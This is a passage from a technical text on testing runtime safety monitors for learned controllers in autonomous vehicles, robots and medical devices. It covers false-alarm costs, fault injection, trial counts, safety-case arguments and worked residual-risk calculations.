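Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) show in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* how much the choice of measure matters. They score a monitor by its safety gain (the hazard it removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the useful work lost). In one example, they simulated a car whose emergency brakes relied on a learned pedestrian detector. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare or other effects degraded the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or detections were inconsistent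 between consecutive frames.

Judging by the published scores, the monitor did well on individual frames, flagging about three-quarters of those in which the detector made an error and only about 9 per cent of the others. But about 15 per cent of the 53 runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those collisions. It also cut driving time by 80 per cent. A 9 per cent false-alarm rate was too high because each run had 220 frames and a single alarm ended the drive. A car that could set off again after a check would lose less time.

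A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another example from Guerin and colleagues, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It appeared to remove 80 per cent of the hazard when they scored each site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone chose. The monitor sometimes rejected the only safe site.

### Time to hazard in an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas reads a diabetic patient's blood glucose and sets the dose of an insulin pump. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues tested monitors for such devices by injecting faults into the control software during simulations of 20 patients (*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, 2021). They measured the time from the fault to the dangerous state (time to hazard) and the time from the alarm to the dangerous state (reaction time).

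The hazard occurred about three hours after the fault on average, and the team's own monitor gave about two hours' warning. These times are long because insulin acts slowly. The monitor used rules such as "do not reduce insulin when glucose is high and rising and little insulin is active", with limits learned for each patient.

Zhou and colleagues then repeated the simulations with several monitors, each of which could correct the dose in the same way.

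| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with limits learned for each patient | 54% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39% | 177 |
| Model that predicts the next glucose level | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree gave the longest warning, but it prevented fewer hazards than the rules and caused far more. It raised many false alarms, and the correction for predicted high glucose was a fixed maximum dose of insulin, which could endanger the patient.

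The simulated patients neither ate nor exercised. Both affect glucose, so the monitors might do worse in daily life.

### What would have happened after a different response

To judge whether one particular alarm came in time, testers need to know what would have happened if the system had responded at that moment. A simulator can show this, because testers can return to the same moment and try something else. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this on a large scale in their October 2026 study of RESCUE, a method for testing monitors on robot arms with learned controllers:

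1. Let the robot attempt a task, and save the complete state of the robot and its controller every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Restore a saved state and let the robot continue, repeating this 4 to 16 times with small random disturbances to its movements.
3. Restore the same state and run a scripted recovery instead. The robot freezes, lowers and releases any object it may be holding, pulls back its arm and then returns control to the learned controller.
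4. Make a cautious estimate of the chance of success for each choice, and call the state recoverable if either estimate is at least 50 per cent.

To be useful, an alarm must come no later than the last state from which the system can still recover. The study covered 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches from the saved states.

In the main test, one controller failed in 66 of 481 runs. In only 14 of those failures was there a point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding by continuing. The number rose to 34 when the robot could either continue or use the scripted recovery. In the other 32, neither option had a good chance of working at any point, so a better monitor would not have helped without a better recovery.

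The same script did harm when the team deliberately weakened the controller by disturbing its movements. Of 87 failures, 51 were recoverable if the robot continued, but only 41 were recoverable if it used the script. A monitor's test results therefore apply only to the response used in the test.

A late alarm also does not prove that a monitor is poor. For the first controller, alarms raised at random moments came too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures, because the last recoverable state often came early in the run. Testers should therefore compare a monitor's timing with that of random alarms on the same runs.

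### When false alarms cost more than they save

Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also considered a simple response in which the robot stops, someone resets it and it tries again. Stopping a failing run early saves time, but stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes a reset and another attempt. The two effects balance when the false-alarm rate is

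f* = (p × d × S) / ((1 − p) × L)

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, S is the saving from each detected failure and L is the loss from each false alarm.

The study measures costs in resets and assumes that one reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. One of its monitors raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for some time. The published figures give the following result for 1,000 runs:

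1. About 137 runs fail, and the monitor detects 88 per cent of them, or 121.
2. It stops those runs at step 133 on average, whereas they would otherwise time out at step 220. The 87 steps saved are worth 0.09 resets per run, or about 10.8 resets in total.
3. Each false alarm costs 1.24 resets, which covers the reset and the new attempt, minus the time saved by cutting the first attempt short.
4. The saving therefore pays for 10.8/1.24 = 8.7 false alarms among the 863 runs that would have succeeded, a rate of 1.0 per cent.

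The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, or about 63 false alarms. These used 78 resets to save 11, so the team would have done better to ignore the monitor. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168 came much closer to saving as many resets as it used.

Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than 2.8 to 3.3 per cent with this controller and 2.0 to 2.4 per cent with the other. These limits are tight because most runs succeed and a reset is expensive.

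Good detection scores did not reveal this problem. The study evaluated monitors on five common measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed in 61 of 75 cases. Yet using a monitor did not lower the cost in any of the 15 comparisons with never intervening. The cases overlap, so the counts are not independent evidence, but they are a strong reason to test the complete response.

The detection scores were also inflated because all 262 failures were timeouts, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When the team limited the scores to an early part of each run, the hand-movement monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

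The cost result does not apply to monitors that prevent injury. In this study, a missed failure wasted some time before ending in the same reset as a detected one. If each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and every alarm came in time to prevent it, the same calculation would allow a false-alarm rate of about 11 per cent, so the monitor's 7.25 per cent would be acceptable. The study also ran entirely in simulation and used assumed rather than measured costs. Another team can reuse the formula, but it needs its own figures for harm, delay and the dangers of the response.

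### Finding the last useful moment

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts what a robot should observe if its planned movements work, and raises an alarm when the observations differ. The controller then rewrites the rest of the plan, which normally takes 0.3 seconds. The robot continues with the old plan during that time.

An alarm counted as timely only if the new plan could take effect while at least one of the tested repairs still worked. The monitor gave timely alarms for 77.9 per cent of failures caused by disturbances such as a knock to an object, compared with 48.6 per cent for a version that did not use the robot's planned movements. The full monitor intervened needlessly in 4.8 per cent of normal runs.

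A timely alarm did not guarantee that a repair would prevent failure. Liu and colleagues restored runs to the moment of the first alarm and compared what happened with and without one repair. The repair prevented failure in 16.9 per cent of the runs that would have failed without it, but caused failure in 2.8 per cent of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, repairs prevent more failures than they cause only if at least 14 per cent of alarms occur in runs that would otherwise fail. The share could easily be lower for a very reliable robot.

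Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, found the last useful moment on a physical robot as well as in simulation. An arm carried an object on a flat tray at full speed, and the object sometimes fell off. The team repeated each failed run with an emergency stop halfway through, then tried a later stop if the object stayed on the tray or an earlier one if it fell. For a run that fails after 0.86 seconds, about five repeats locate the moment to within one frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera.

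This search assumes that if a stop works at one moment, it also works at every earlier moment. The RESCUE results give some reason to doubt this, because in 8 of 20 failures that its team examined more closely, the scripted recovery's chance of success did not simply decline over time. A sudden stop while the tray is accelerating might also throw the object off, whereas a slightly later stop might not. Testers should therefore also try a few stops at moments the search skipped.

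In the physical tests, one version of the monitor had a precision of 94.4 per cent and a recall of 98.5 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct and timely. Recall normally means the share of failures detected, but Shangguan and colleagues count late alarms as false alarms instead of misses. A monitor that gave timely alarms for half of all failures and late alarms for the rest would therefore have a recall of 100 per cent. A specification should count every late alarm as a miss.

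On average, the correct alarms came after about 93 per cent of the time before the last useful stop had passed. Shangguan and colleagues treat a high percentage as good because the robot keeps working for longer, but it also leaves little room for delay. If the last useful stop is at 0.8 seconds, an alarm at 93 per cent leaves 56 milliseconds.

Neither study tested collisions with moving traffic. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, simulated a one-tenth-scale car crossing the paths of six others. In 309 of 2,000 scenarios, the car crashed although braking could have prevented it. The team compared 15 detectors based on distance and speed with a monitor that measured how hard the car's planning software was working to avoid the other cars. At least one of them gave a timely warning in 231 of the crashes. In the other 78, alarms came too late, typically by 0.05 seconds.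 A test that ignored timing would have counted all 309 crashes as detected by the combined system.

Chahine and colleagues then repeated the 85 crashes that only the planning monitor had caught in time, applying full braking as soon as it raised the alarm. This prevented 82 of them. They acknowledge that they have not tried braking at moments without an alarm, which might have prevented many of the same crashes. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show how much the monitor contributed.

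If harm occurs despite an alarm, testers should record whether the alarm was late or the response failed, because a better detector will not fix a weak fallback. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that detection was missing or late in 9 of 30 unsuccessful runs with injected faults. It attributes the other 21 failures mainly to the fallback's limited ability to recover.

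### How monitors fail

The tests so far assume that the monitor is running and has good data. The table gives a test for each type of monitor failure that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists. It adds tests for corrupted inputs and for shared causes that could make both the monitor and the controller fail.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | No rule covers a robot that grasps the wrong object | Inject faults chosen by people who did not design the monitor; replay past incidents |
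| Stale data | The camera freezes on one image | Delay, freeze and drop readings |
| Wrong threshold | The limit suits a different site | Run the monitor silently at the new site |
| Outage | The monitoring program crashes | Stop the program, cut its power and disconnect it, one at a time |
| Alert overload | A power cut makes many cars ask for help | Hold a drill with many simultaneous alarms |
| Shared cause | The monitor and controller use the same faulty sensor | Make the shared part fail and check that something else responds |
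| Corrupted input | An outsider can influence a reading | In simulation, make the untrusted readings wrong but plausible |

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and observing the result. Zhou and colleagues forced values to zero or to their limits, stopped them from updating, or added errors to them. They varied the timing and duration of the faults and the patient's starting glucose, which gave 882 simulations per patient.

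Many injected faults are harmless. In one of the two simulators, only 33.9 per cent of the runs became hazardous, and the figure ranged from 6.7 to 92.4 per cent between patients. Testers should calculate the miss rate from the hazardous runs only, because including the harmless ones will make the monitor look better than it is. They also need to run each case without the fault, because in 7.1 per cent of the hazardous simulations the patient was already in danger before the fault began.

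A monitor trained on injected faults can learn to recognise those faults rather than the danger. The learned monitors in the pancreas study scored at least 48.9 per cent lower on simulations without injected faults, while the rule-based monitor scored 3.9 per cent lower. Teams should therefore keep some types of fault out of training and use them only in the final test.

Thresholds should stay fixed during these tests, because nobody will retune them when a sensor slows down in service. Chahine and colleagues kept theirs fixed when they delayed every measurement by 100 milliseconds. The number of crashes that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 969, presumably because the car was also steering by delayed data. The share of those crashes that only the planning monitor caught fell from 27.5 to 19.8 per cent.

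That monitor also shares a weakness with the controller, since its signal comes from the controller's own calculations. When the planning software cannot find a valid solution, the monitor gets no new signal and keeps using the last one. This could happen just when the car is in trouble, so the specification should count each such failure as a missing reading.

The pancreas monitor similarly depends on the same glucose readings as the controller. Zhou and colleagues assume that these readings are correct or that other safeguards protect them. If a sensor wrongly reports high glucose, the controller could give an excessive dose and the monitor could fail to flag it. Testing the monitor only with faults in the control software would not reveal this problem.

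Deliberate tampering needs separate treatment because it does not behave like random error. Al-Eryani proves that if an attacker can influence too many of a monitor's inputs, a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce identical readings. No improvement to the monitor's software can then tell them apart. The team should identify which inputs outsiders cannot influence and test whether those inputs alone are enough to trigger a safe response.

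### Replay and silent operation

Replay means running a monitor on recorded data. It requires few resources and allows a fair comparison because every monitor receives the same readings. It can also show whether a new version would have detected past incidents. However, it cannot show what responding to an alarm would have achieved, because the recorded system carries on as if no alarm had sounded. Measuring how much harm a response prevents requires a simulator or a repeat of the physical run.

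A simulator must also restore the original situation accurately. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 3,000 saved states and found that the robot's movements matched the originals exactly. But a stricter check showed that some restored runs had the wrong sensor noise, and the team had to repeat them.

In silent operation, often called shadow mode, the monitor runs on a working system and logs its alarms without triggering a response. The run continues after an alarm, so testers can see whether a failure follows without a response changing the outcome. Liu and colleagues checked their false-alarm rate on 1,800 silent simulated runs that they had not used for calibration.

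Running a monitor silently is the best way to find a wrong threshold before anyone relies on its alarms. In the RESCUE study, one monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent had an actual rate of 26.5 per cent on new data. Wrong thresholds can also cause misses. When Zhou and colleagues replaced each patient's own limits with limits learned from other patients, the miss rate rose from at most 2 per cent to between 21 and 28 per cent in the three patients for whom they report results.

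Another safeguard, such as a safety driver or the existing monitor, has to protect people during a silent trial. The trial also doesn't test the response. Once responses are active, the system may enter situations that never arose in silent operation, such as restarting on a slope after an automatic stop. A team should therefore follow the silent trial with a limited one in which the monitor can act, perhaps at low speed or on a closed site.

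### Drills

Many responses involve people, and software tests do not measure how those people perform. In a small survey of developers, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) found that the most common way of handling a violation was to notify a human operator, chosen by 30 per cent of respondents, while another 20 per cent chose handing control to the operator.

A drill should measure the time from the alarm until the correct action takes effect, not until someone acknowledges the message. Some drills should happen at night, without notice, or with the first contact unavailable. Some should also simulate false alarms, because staff who know that every drill simulates a real emergency have no reason to check the evidence.

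Overload needs a separate drill. If 40 cars ask for help at once and five operators take 30 seconds per request, five cars get an answer after 30 seconds and the next five after a minute. If each car stops waiting after 45 seconds, 35 of them must use their own fallback. A test with one car would miss this problem because an operator would answer it in 30 seconds. The drill should include those 35 cars and check that they do not block one another.

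### How many trials are enough

A monitor that catches every failure in a test may still miss some in service. If its true miss rate is 1 per cent, the chance that it catches n independent failures in a row is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. A team that sees no misses in 299 trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same number for pass-or-fail tests of products. Quality Digest gives the general formula:

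n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R is the success rate that the team wants to demonstrate. The result is rounded up.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

As with the runway excursions, the team must decide before the test whether to allow a miss. Allowing one makes a good monitor less likely to fail the test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss.

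Each trial has to contain a real failure of the assumption, and the monitor passes only if its alarm leaves enough time for the response. Replaying one recording 299 times counts as one trial. Trials that differ only slightly also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. For example, the 481 task variants in the main RESCUE test came from ten basic tasks.

The result also applies only to the mixture of failures in the test. If a team divides 300 trials equally among ten types of fault and sees no misses, it can claim a miss rate below 1 per cent for that mixture, but only below about 10 per cent for any one type, which had just 30 trials. If the most dangerous fault is a frozen camera, the team needs about 300 independent trials with frozen cameras to make the 1 per cent claim for that fault, in the range of light, weather and speed that the system will meet. A safety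 case that relies on the miss rate should state these conditions.

False alarms require a separate test, on runs in which nothing goes wrong. In the worked RESCUE example, the monitor could raise false alarms in at most 1.0 per cent of successful runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version met that limit, the team would need about 300 successful runs without a false alarm.

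## Using monitoring specifications in a safety case

In a safety case, a monitoring specification can check whether a claim still holds or describe one of the safeguards that make the claim true. The York table's count of missed pedestrians is only a check. If the team stopped counting, the cars would not immediately become more dangerous, but nobody would find out if the test results no longer applied. The 0.3 rule for the taxiing aircraft is also a safeguard, because the monitor helps keep the aircraft on the runway by stopping it.

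To tell the difference, a reviewer can remove the monitor from the argument and see whether the claim still has enough support. If it does not, the safety case needs evidence that the alarm sounds in time and that the response works. Teams can fail to notice when a check becomes a safeguard. For example, engineers might add an alarm for blurred camera images as a precaution, then a year later cite that alarm to justify driving in light fog.

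### Where each field supports the argument

Companies that use safety performance indicators usually don't write down their argument for relying on them, so Ratiu and colleagues set it out as a pattern. The top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the system's life. Three claims support it: the company has defined suitable indicators, it collects and analyses violations in time, and it responds adequately. Each field of a monitoring specification supports a different part of this pattern.

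| Field | Claim that it supports | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The indicators cover the important parts of the safety case | A record of how the team searched for assumptions |
| Signal and update rate | The fleet collects violations dependably | Tests with frozen, late and missing data |
| Threshold | Warnings come early enough to prevent losses | Detection delays and miss rates from trials |
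| Response and deadline | The response is adequate and timely | Trials of the complete response |
| Resolving authority | The company has clear responsibilities for analysing violations | Drills and staffing records |

The responses in the pattern are changes to the safety case, operations or the system itself, so they do not include a car braking on its own. If a monitor acts as a safeguard, the safety case needs a further claim, such as "if the camera freezes, the car stops before it can reach anything it failed to see".

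Ratiu and colleagues also list 11 challenges to their own argument, for example that a response may come too late to prevent losses. They then propose eight indicators of how well the other indicators are working. Three of these are especially useful because they reveal problems in the company rather than in the vehicle:

- New violations arrive before the team has finished analysing earlier ones.
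- The team cannot find the cause of a violation.
- The same violation recurs after the response.

Ratiu and colleagues leave several claims unchallenged, including the claim that the fleet collects its data dependably. They consider this claim less uncertain, which seems optimistic, because a report of no violations can mean either that the cars are safe or that their uploads have failed. Each car should therefore also report how many miles its violation count covers. They describe the pattern as initial work and have not yet validated the eight indicators.

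### A controller that is safe only if its predictions are

One way to organise the argument for a learned controller comes from Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their example is an artificial pancreas in which a network predicts the patient's blood glucose and a separate control algorithm uses the prediction to set the insulin dose. Their template has three parts:

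1. Assume that the network's outputs are safe.
2. Argue that the control algorithm treats the patient safely if that assumption holds.
3. Argue separately that the network is safe, both as developed and as part of the working device.

This lets engineers analyse the control algorithm without understanding the network. However, the second part establishes only a conditional claim. If the network starts predicting badly, that claim is still true but no longer protects the patient. The protection depends on the third part, and Bagheri and colleagues develop only half of it. They leave out the argument about the network in the working device, including any checks during use.

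Their results show why that half matters. They trained a network on simulated patients to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. Its root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors more weight, was 3.03 mg/dL, well within their limit of 12. They then used formal verification, which checks every possible input within a chosen range, to test whether the network's predictions followed basic physiology, such as a rise in glucose after a large meal. At first, the network violated every property they checked. Some properties held after they narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error.

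The low average error was weak evidence because only 0.25 per cent of the data came from outside the healthy glucose range. If the test data had the same mix, the network could have been wrong by 40 mg/dL on every reading outside that range and by 2.3 mg/dL on the others, and the average error would still have been 3.03 mg/dL.

Monitoring can supply part of the missing argument. The checks below are invented, but most of the conditions come from the requirements that Bagheri and colleagues list.

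| Condition that must hold | Check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are accurate | Compare each prediction with the sensor reading 30 minutes later | Every five minutes |
| Inputs are within the range that the verification covered | Compare the past hour's readings with that range | Every five minutes |
| The glucose sensor is accurate | Compare it with a finger-prick test | On a fixed schedule |
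| The patient resembles those in the training data | Check age, weight and type of insulin | At set-up and after any change |
| Predictions arrive on time | Check the age of the latest prediction | Continuously |

Few learned controllers allow the first check, which is possible here because the actual glucose level is known half an hour after each prediction. In the pancreas simulations by Zhou and colleagues, hazards took about three hours on average to develop after a fault, so an alarm after 30 minutes would often be early enough. The comparison has to allow for any insulin that the pump delivers in the meantime, because a correct prediction of high glucose will look wrong if the pump prevents it.

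The second check reveals a gap in the proof. One verified property limits how far predicted glucose can change in five minutes, but the widest range of past readings for which the team reports verifying it is 109 to 180 mg/dL. A patient at 80 and falling is outside that range just when a good prediction matters most. Stopping the device whenever glucose fell below 109 would make it useless, since readings of 70 to 109 are healthy. Below 109, the safety case therefore needs another safeguard, such as Bagheri and colleagues' requirement to suspend insulin when measured glucose falls below a set level. This safeguard depends on the sensor but not on the network.

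With these checks, the control algorithm protects the patient while the assumption holds, and the alarm and fallback take over when it doesn't. The patient is still in danger if the assumption fails and the alarm or fallback fails too, so the safety case needs an estimate of how often that will happen.

### Calculating the remaining risk

The estimate multiplies three factors:

rate of harm = rate at which the assumption fails × chance that the alarm is missed, late or ineffective × chance of harm without protection

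In an invented example, a company runs 100 driverless cars that use a camera network to detect obstacles. A separate monitor uses radar to find obstacles the network has missed, and brakes the car.

1. The network misses an obstacle in the car's path twice per 1,000 hours of driving.
2. The team runs 2,000 trials in which the network misses an obstacle. The alarm fails to sound in 80 and is too late in 50. In another 60 it is in time, but the braking does not prevent a collision. Protection therefore fails in 190 trials, or 9.5 per cent.
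3. One in ten of these collisions injures someone. The others involve objects such as empty boxes.

The injury rate is 0.002 × 0.095 × 0.1 = 0.000019 per hour, or about one injury every 53,000 hours. If each car drives ten hours a day, the fleet will injure someone about every 53 days. Few people would accept that, so the company has to improve the network, the monitor or the brakes before release.

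The calculation also shows which field to improve. A better signal or threshold reduces missed alarms, a higher update rate reduces late ones, and a stronger response is more likely to work. The resolving authority affects the first factor in the calculation, because releasing a car before engineers have fixed the cause allows the same failure to happen again.

The first factor is often the hardest to estimate. If the team counts only the missed obstacles that set off the alarm, it leaves out the ones the monitor also missed. A safety case should therefore use a cautious upper estimate for each factor and state where the figure came from.

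### When rain defeats both safeguards

Multiplying the three averages works only if protection is equally likely to fail whenever the network misses something. Heavy rain can break this assumption by blurring the camera images and interfering with the radar. Suppose the cars spend 5 per cent of their hours in heavy rain, and the team ran 5 per cent of its trials in it.

| | Dry or light rain | Heavy rain |
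|---|---|---|
| Share of driving hours | 95% | 5% |
| Missed obstacles per 1,000 hours | 1 | 21 |
| Trials in which protection failed | 95 of 1,900 (5%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Collisions per 1,000 hours in these conditions | 0.05 | 19.95 |

The averages are still two missed obstacles per 1,000 hours and protection that fails in 9.5 per cent of trials. But many of the missed obstacles now occur when the monitor is almost useless. Weighting the last row by driving hours gives 1.045 collisions per 1,000 hours, whereas multiplying the averages gave 0.19. The true risk is 5.5 times the first estimate, so the fleet would injure someone about every ten days.

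The team mistakenly allocated its trials in proportion to driving hours. More than half of the missed obstacles occur in heavy rain, so more than half of the trials should have taken place in those conditions. Calculating the risk separately for each condition avoids this mistake and also helps identify a way to reduce the risk. Parking the cars in heavy rain would remove about 95 per cent of the risk, but also 5 per cent of the driving hours. The safety case would then depend on detecting heavy rain, so the monitoring specification needs a separate entry for that detection.

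*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in a driving simulator. The car had a camera-based learned controller and a radar-based emergency braking system. The braking system prevented about 83 per cent of collisions in the driest conditions, about 5 per cent in the heaviest rain and none when the radar had failed.

ReSonAte recalculates the risk while the car drives. It multiplies the rate of dangerous encounters by each safeguard's chance of failing, given the current weather and any detected faults. It assumes that the safeguards share no other causes of failure, so the estimate will be too low if nobody has listed a power fault that can disable the cameras and the radar together.

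Across 608 simulated scenes, the recalculated risk matched the number of collisions better than the best fixed rate did, although the recalculated risk was often too high in the most dangerous scenes. The simulated car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, so the result gives little indication of how well the method would work for a car that crashes once in a million hours.

The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its data lengthen each processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. Hartsell and colleagues also smooth the estimate over 20 cycles, which would take more than four seconds at the longer cycle time. That is fast enough to slow a car as rain gets heavier, but too slow to avoid a pedestrian.

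### Updating the argument after a breach

If the estimated risk exceeds a set threshold, ReSonAte can mark the corresponding claim in the safety case as invalid and stop the car. Engineers then have to work out which other claims are in doubt and what evidence would restore them.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed that a safety case should change as operational data arrives. *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* (Jaradat and Punnekkat) summarises this approach as a cycle of four activities: identify the uncertainties in the safety case, monitor them, analyse the data against thresholds, and respond. The response depends on how far the data changes confidence in a claim, which responses the team has prepared, how much of the process is automatic and how urgently people need to know. The 2015 paper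 used an aviation example to motivate the idea and left a formal method for future work.

Jaradat and Punnekkat apply the cycle to driverless vehicles in a warehouse. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine to cause a hazard, to calculate the highest acceptable failure rate for each important component. They then link each rate to the parts of the safety argument that depend on it. If a component exceeds its rate in service, engineers can see which parts of the argument to review.

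The published example contains an error that makes its thresholds unusable. The limit on the probability of losing obstacle detection is 1 in 10 million per hour, but Jaradat and Punnekkat compare it with the probability of failure over a year. The resulting threshold allows the vehicle's control system to fail only once in about 290 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take more than 33,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Comparing hourly rates with the hourly limit gives a threshold of about one failure in 10 million hours, which the same fleet would accumulate in 14 months.

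*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, describes a NASA project that tried live monitoring on small rovers that map their surroundings. The safety case assumed that two safeguards would each catch 99 per cent of large position errors. In a test, the team moved a rover by hand while monitors flagged impossible changes in its reported position and displayed the results on the ground control screen. The test showed that the monitors ran, but it did not check the 99 per cent figure. Checking it would require counting the errors the safeguards missed, using an independent record of the rover's position. The team had also not yet connected the monitoring results to the safety case, so updating it still depended on someone watching the screen.

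A more complete process comes from Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*:

1. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 0.95, software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log.
2. Engineers identify the affected claims and classify each as valid, invalid or uncertain.
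3. They rank the invalid and uncertain claims by their importance to safety and the cost of new evidence.
4. They produce that evidence by proof, simulation or manual review, then restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far demonstrated only the work done before release, using a computer model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The model gives the robot a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden zone on each of four moves, or about 4 per cent per mission if nothing ends the mission early. Suppose the safety case allows 5 per cent per mission and operating logs show that the true chance is 2 per cent per move. Rerunning the model would give about 8 per cent, so the claim would fail. Their software can rerun the model and rewrite the matching part of the argument when an engineer saves a change to the list of properties to check. Detecting from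 the logs that the 1 per cent figure is wrong remains future work.

Automatic rewriting also cannot establish whether a formula means what its author intended. According to its description, one property in the nuclear example requires the robot to enter a cautious mode whenever it encounters warning-level radiation. Read literally, the formula also requires every mission to encounter such radiation. Someone who understands both the robot and the notation still has to compare each formula with its description.

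New evidence may take weeks, so the response in the monitoring specification has to restrict the robot in the meantime.

The restriction can apply only to the conditions where the evidence shows a problem. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations, such as clear daytime or fog at dawn or dusk, and estimate performance separately for each. They tested the method on an object detector using a public set of driving images. The detector found 65 per cent of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For that situation, the method estimates a detection rate of 25 per cent, with high uncertainty. Those 22 people were fewer than one in a thousand of the total, so the poor result barely affected the overall figure.

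Even 22 cases are informative. If the detector's true rate in fog were 65 per cent and the cases were independent, it would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding five or fewer of 22 people. The cases may not be independent, since several people can appear in one image, but the results would still justify keeping a car that relied on this detector out of fog at dawn and dusk until the team had collected more data.

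CUBICS can also handle uncertainty about which situation the car is in. If the system misses a detection when it is 80 per cent sure that it is raining, it adds 0.8 to the count of missed detections for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. But wrong labels weaken the method. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled results from clear days as fog, the estimate for fog became too favourable.

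The study acknowledges that its method gives old results as much weight as new ones, so a team should start a new count after every update, as with the taxiing aircraft's barrier. The method also cannot warn of situations that nobody has listed, and the number of situations grows rapidly with each added condition. Five conditions with four values each make 1,024 situations. The study covered one component and left runtime monitors to future work.

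### Whether a system may relax its own limits

Once a system can estimate its current risk, its designers may want it to work faster when the risk seems low. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue for this in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*. Engineers cannot predict how an autonomous system will behave in every situation, so a fixed safety case has to make very strict worst-case assumptions. Weiss and Trapp consider it impossible to develop such systems at a reasonable cost under these assumptions. They propose that a system assess its own safety during operation and adjust its performance to the current risk.

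Denney and Pai warn that trading safety against performance in this way can create the conditions for practical drift. They want the design to account for the worst credible effects, and they use operational data to check that the risk stays at the approved level.

Errors in the risk estimate strengthen their case, even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose the true risk is always 1, but the system estimates it as 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. Whenever the estimate is 0.5, the system speeds up, which doubles the risk. The system calculates that the risk is now 1, but the true risk is 2. When the estimate is 1.5, the true risk stays at 1. The average risk is therefore 1.5, because the system speeds up when it underestimates the danger.

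But strict limits can also cause drift. In Denney and Pai's example, the operator loosens the safeguards by hand to move more aircraft, without using any runtime estimate. An approved way to work faster in good conditions might have reduced the pressure to do this. Denney and Pai also allow some relaxation, since one aim of their framework is to identify which safeguards an operator can legitimately relax. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system may relax safeguards by itself during operation. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which concerns robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce, so there is little experience to settle the question.

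Until there is better evidence, a system can reasonably be allowed to tighten its limits whenever its estimated risk rises, but to loosen them only as far as the safety case already supports. The mobile robot described earlier works this way when it slows down near people and speeds up as the gap widens. Engineers calculated a safe speed for each gap in advance, so the safety case already covers moving faster in an empty aisle, but not exceeding the approved top speed because the warehouse has been quiet all week.

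The specification should also limit how much time the system spends at its loosest setting. Suppose the risk at that setting is twice the risk at the strict setting, and the safety case assumes that the system uses it for 10 per cent of its hours. The average risk is then 1.1 times the risk at the strict setting. If the operator gradually increases the share to 60 per cent, without anyone changing a threshold, the average risk rises by 45 per cent, to 1.6 times the risk at the strict setting.

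## A complete specification worked through

In this hypothetical example, a warehouse runs 40 robots for 16 hours a day, for a daily total of 640 robot-hours. A learned controller steers each robot by camera through aisles where people also walk. The safety case depends on three assumptions: the camera detects people in time, its images resemble those in the tests, and missed detections stay as rare as they were in testing. Each assumption needs its own entry in the specification. All the figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to replace them with its own measurements.

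### Detecting a person in time

The camera network is supposed to detect anyone within 4 metres. Each robot also has a laser scanner, which cannot tell a person from a pallet but can find objects that are not on the warehouse map. If the scanner finds such an object within 4 metres and the camera network fails to identify it in three consecutive frames, the robot brakes.

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. With a clearance of 0.3 metres, the distance formula from earlier leaves this much time for the whole delay:

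(4 − 0.75 − 1.6 − 0.3) / (1.5 + 1.6) = 0.43 seconds

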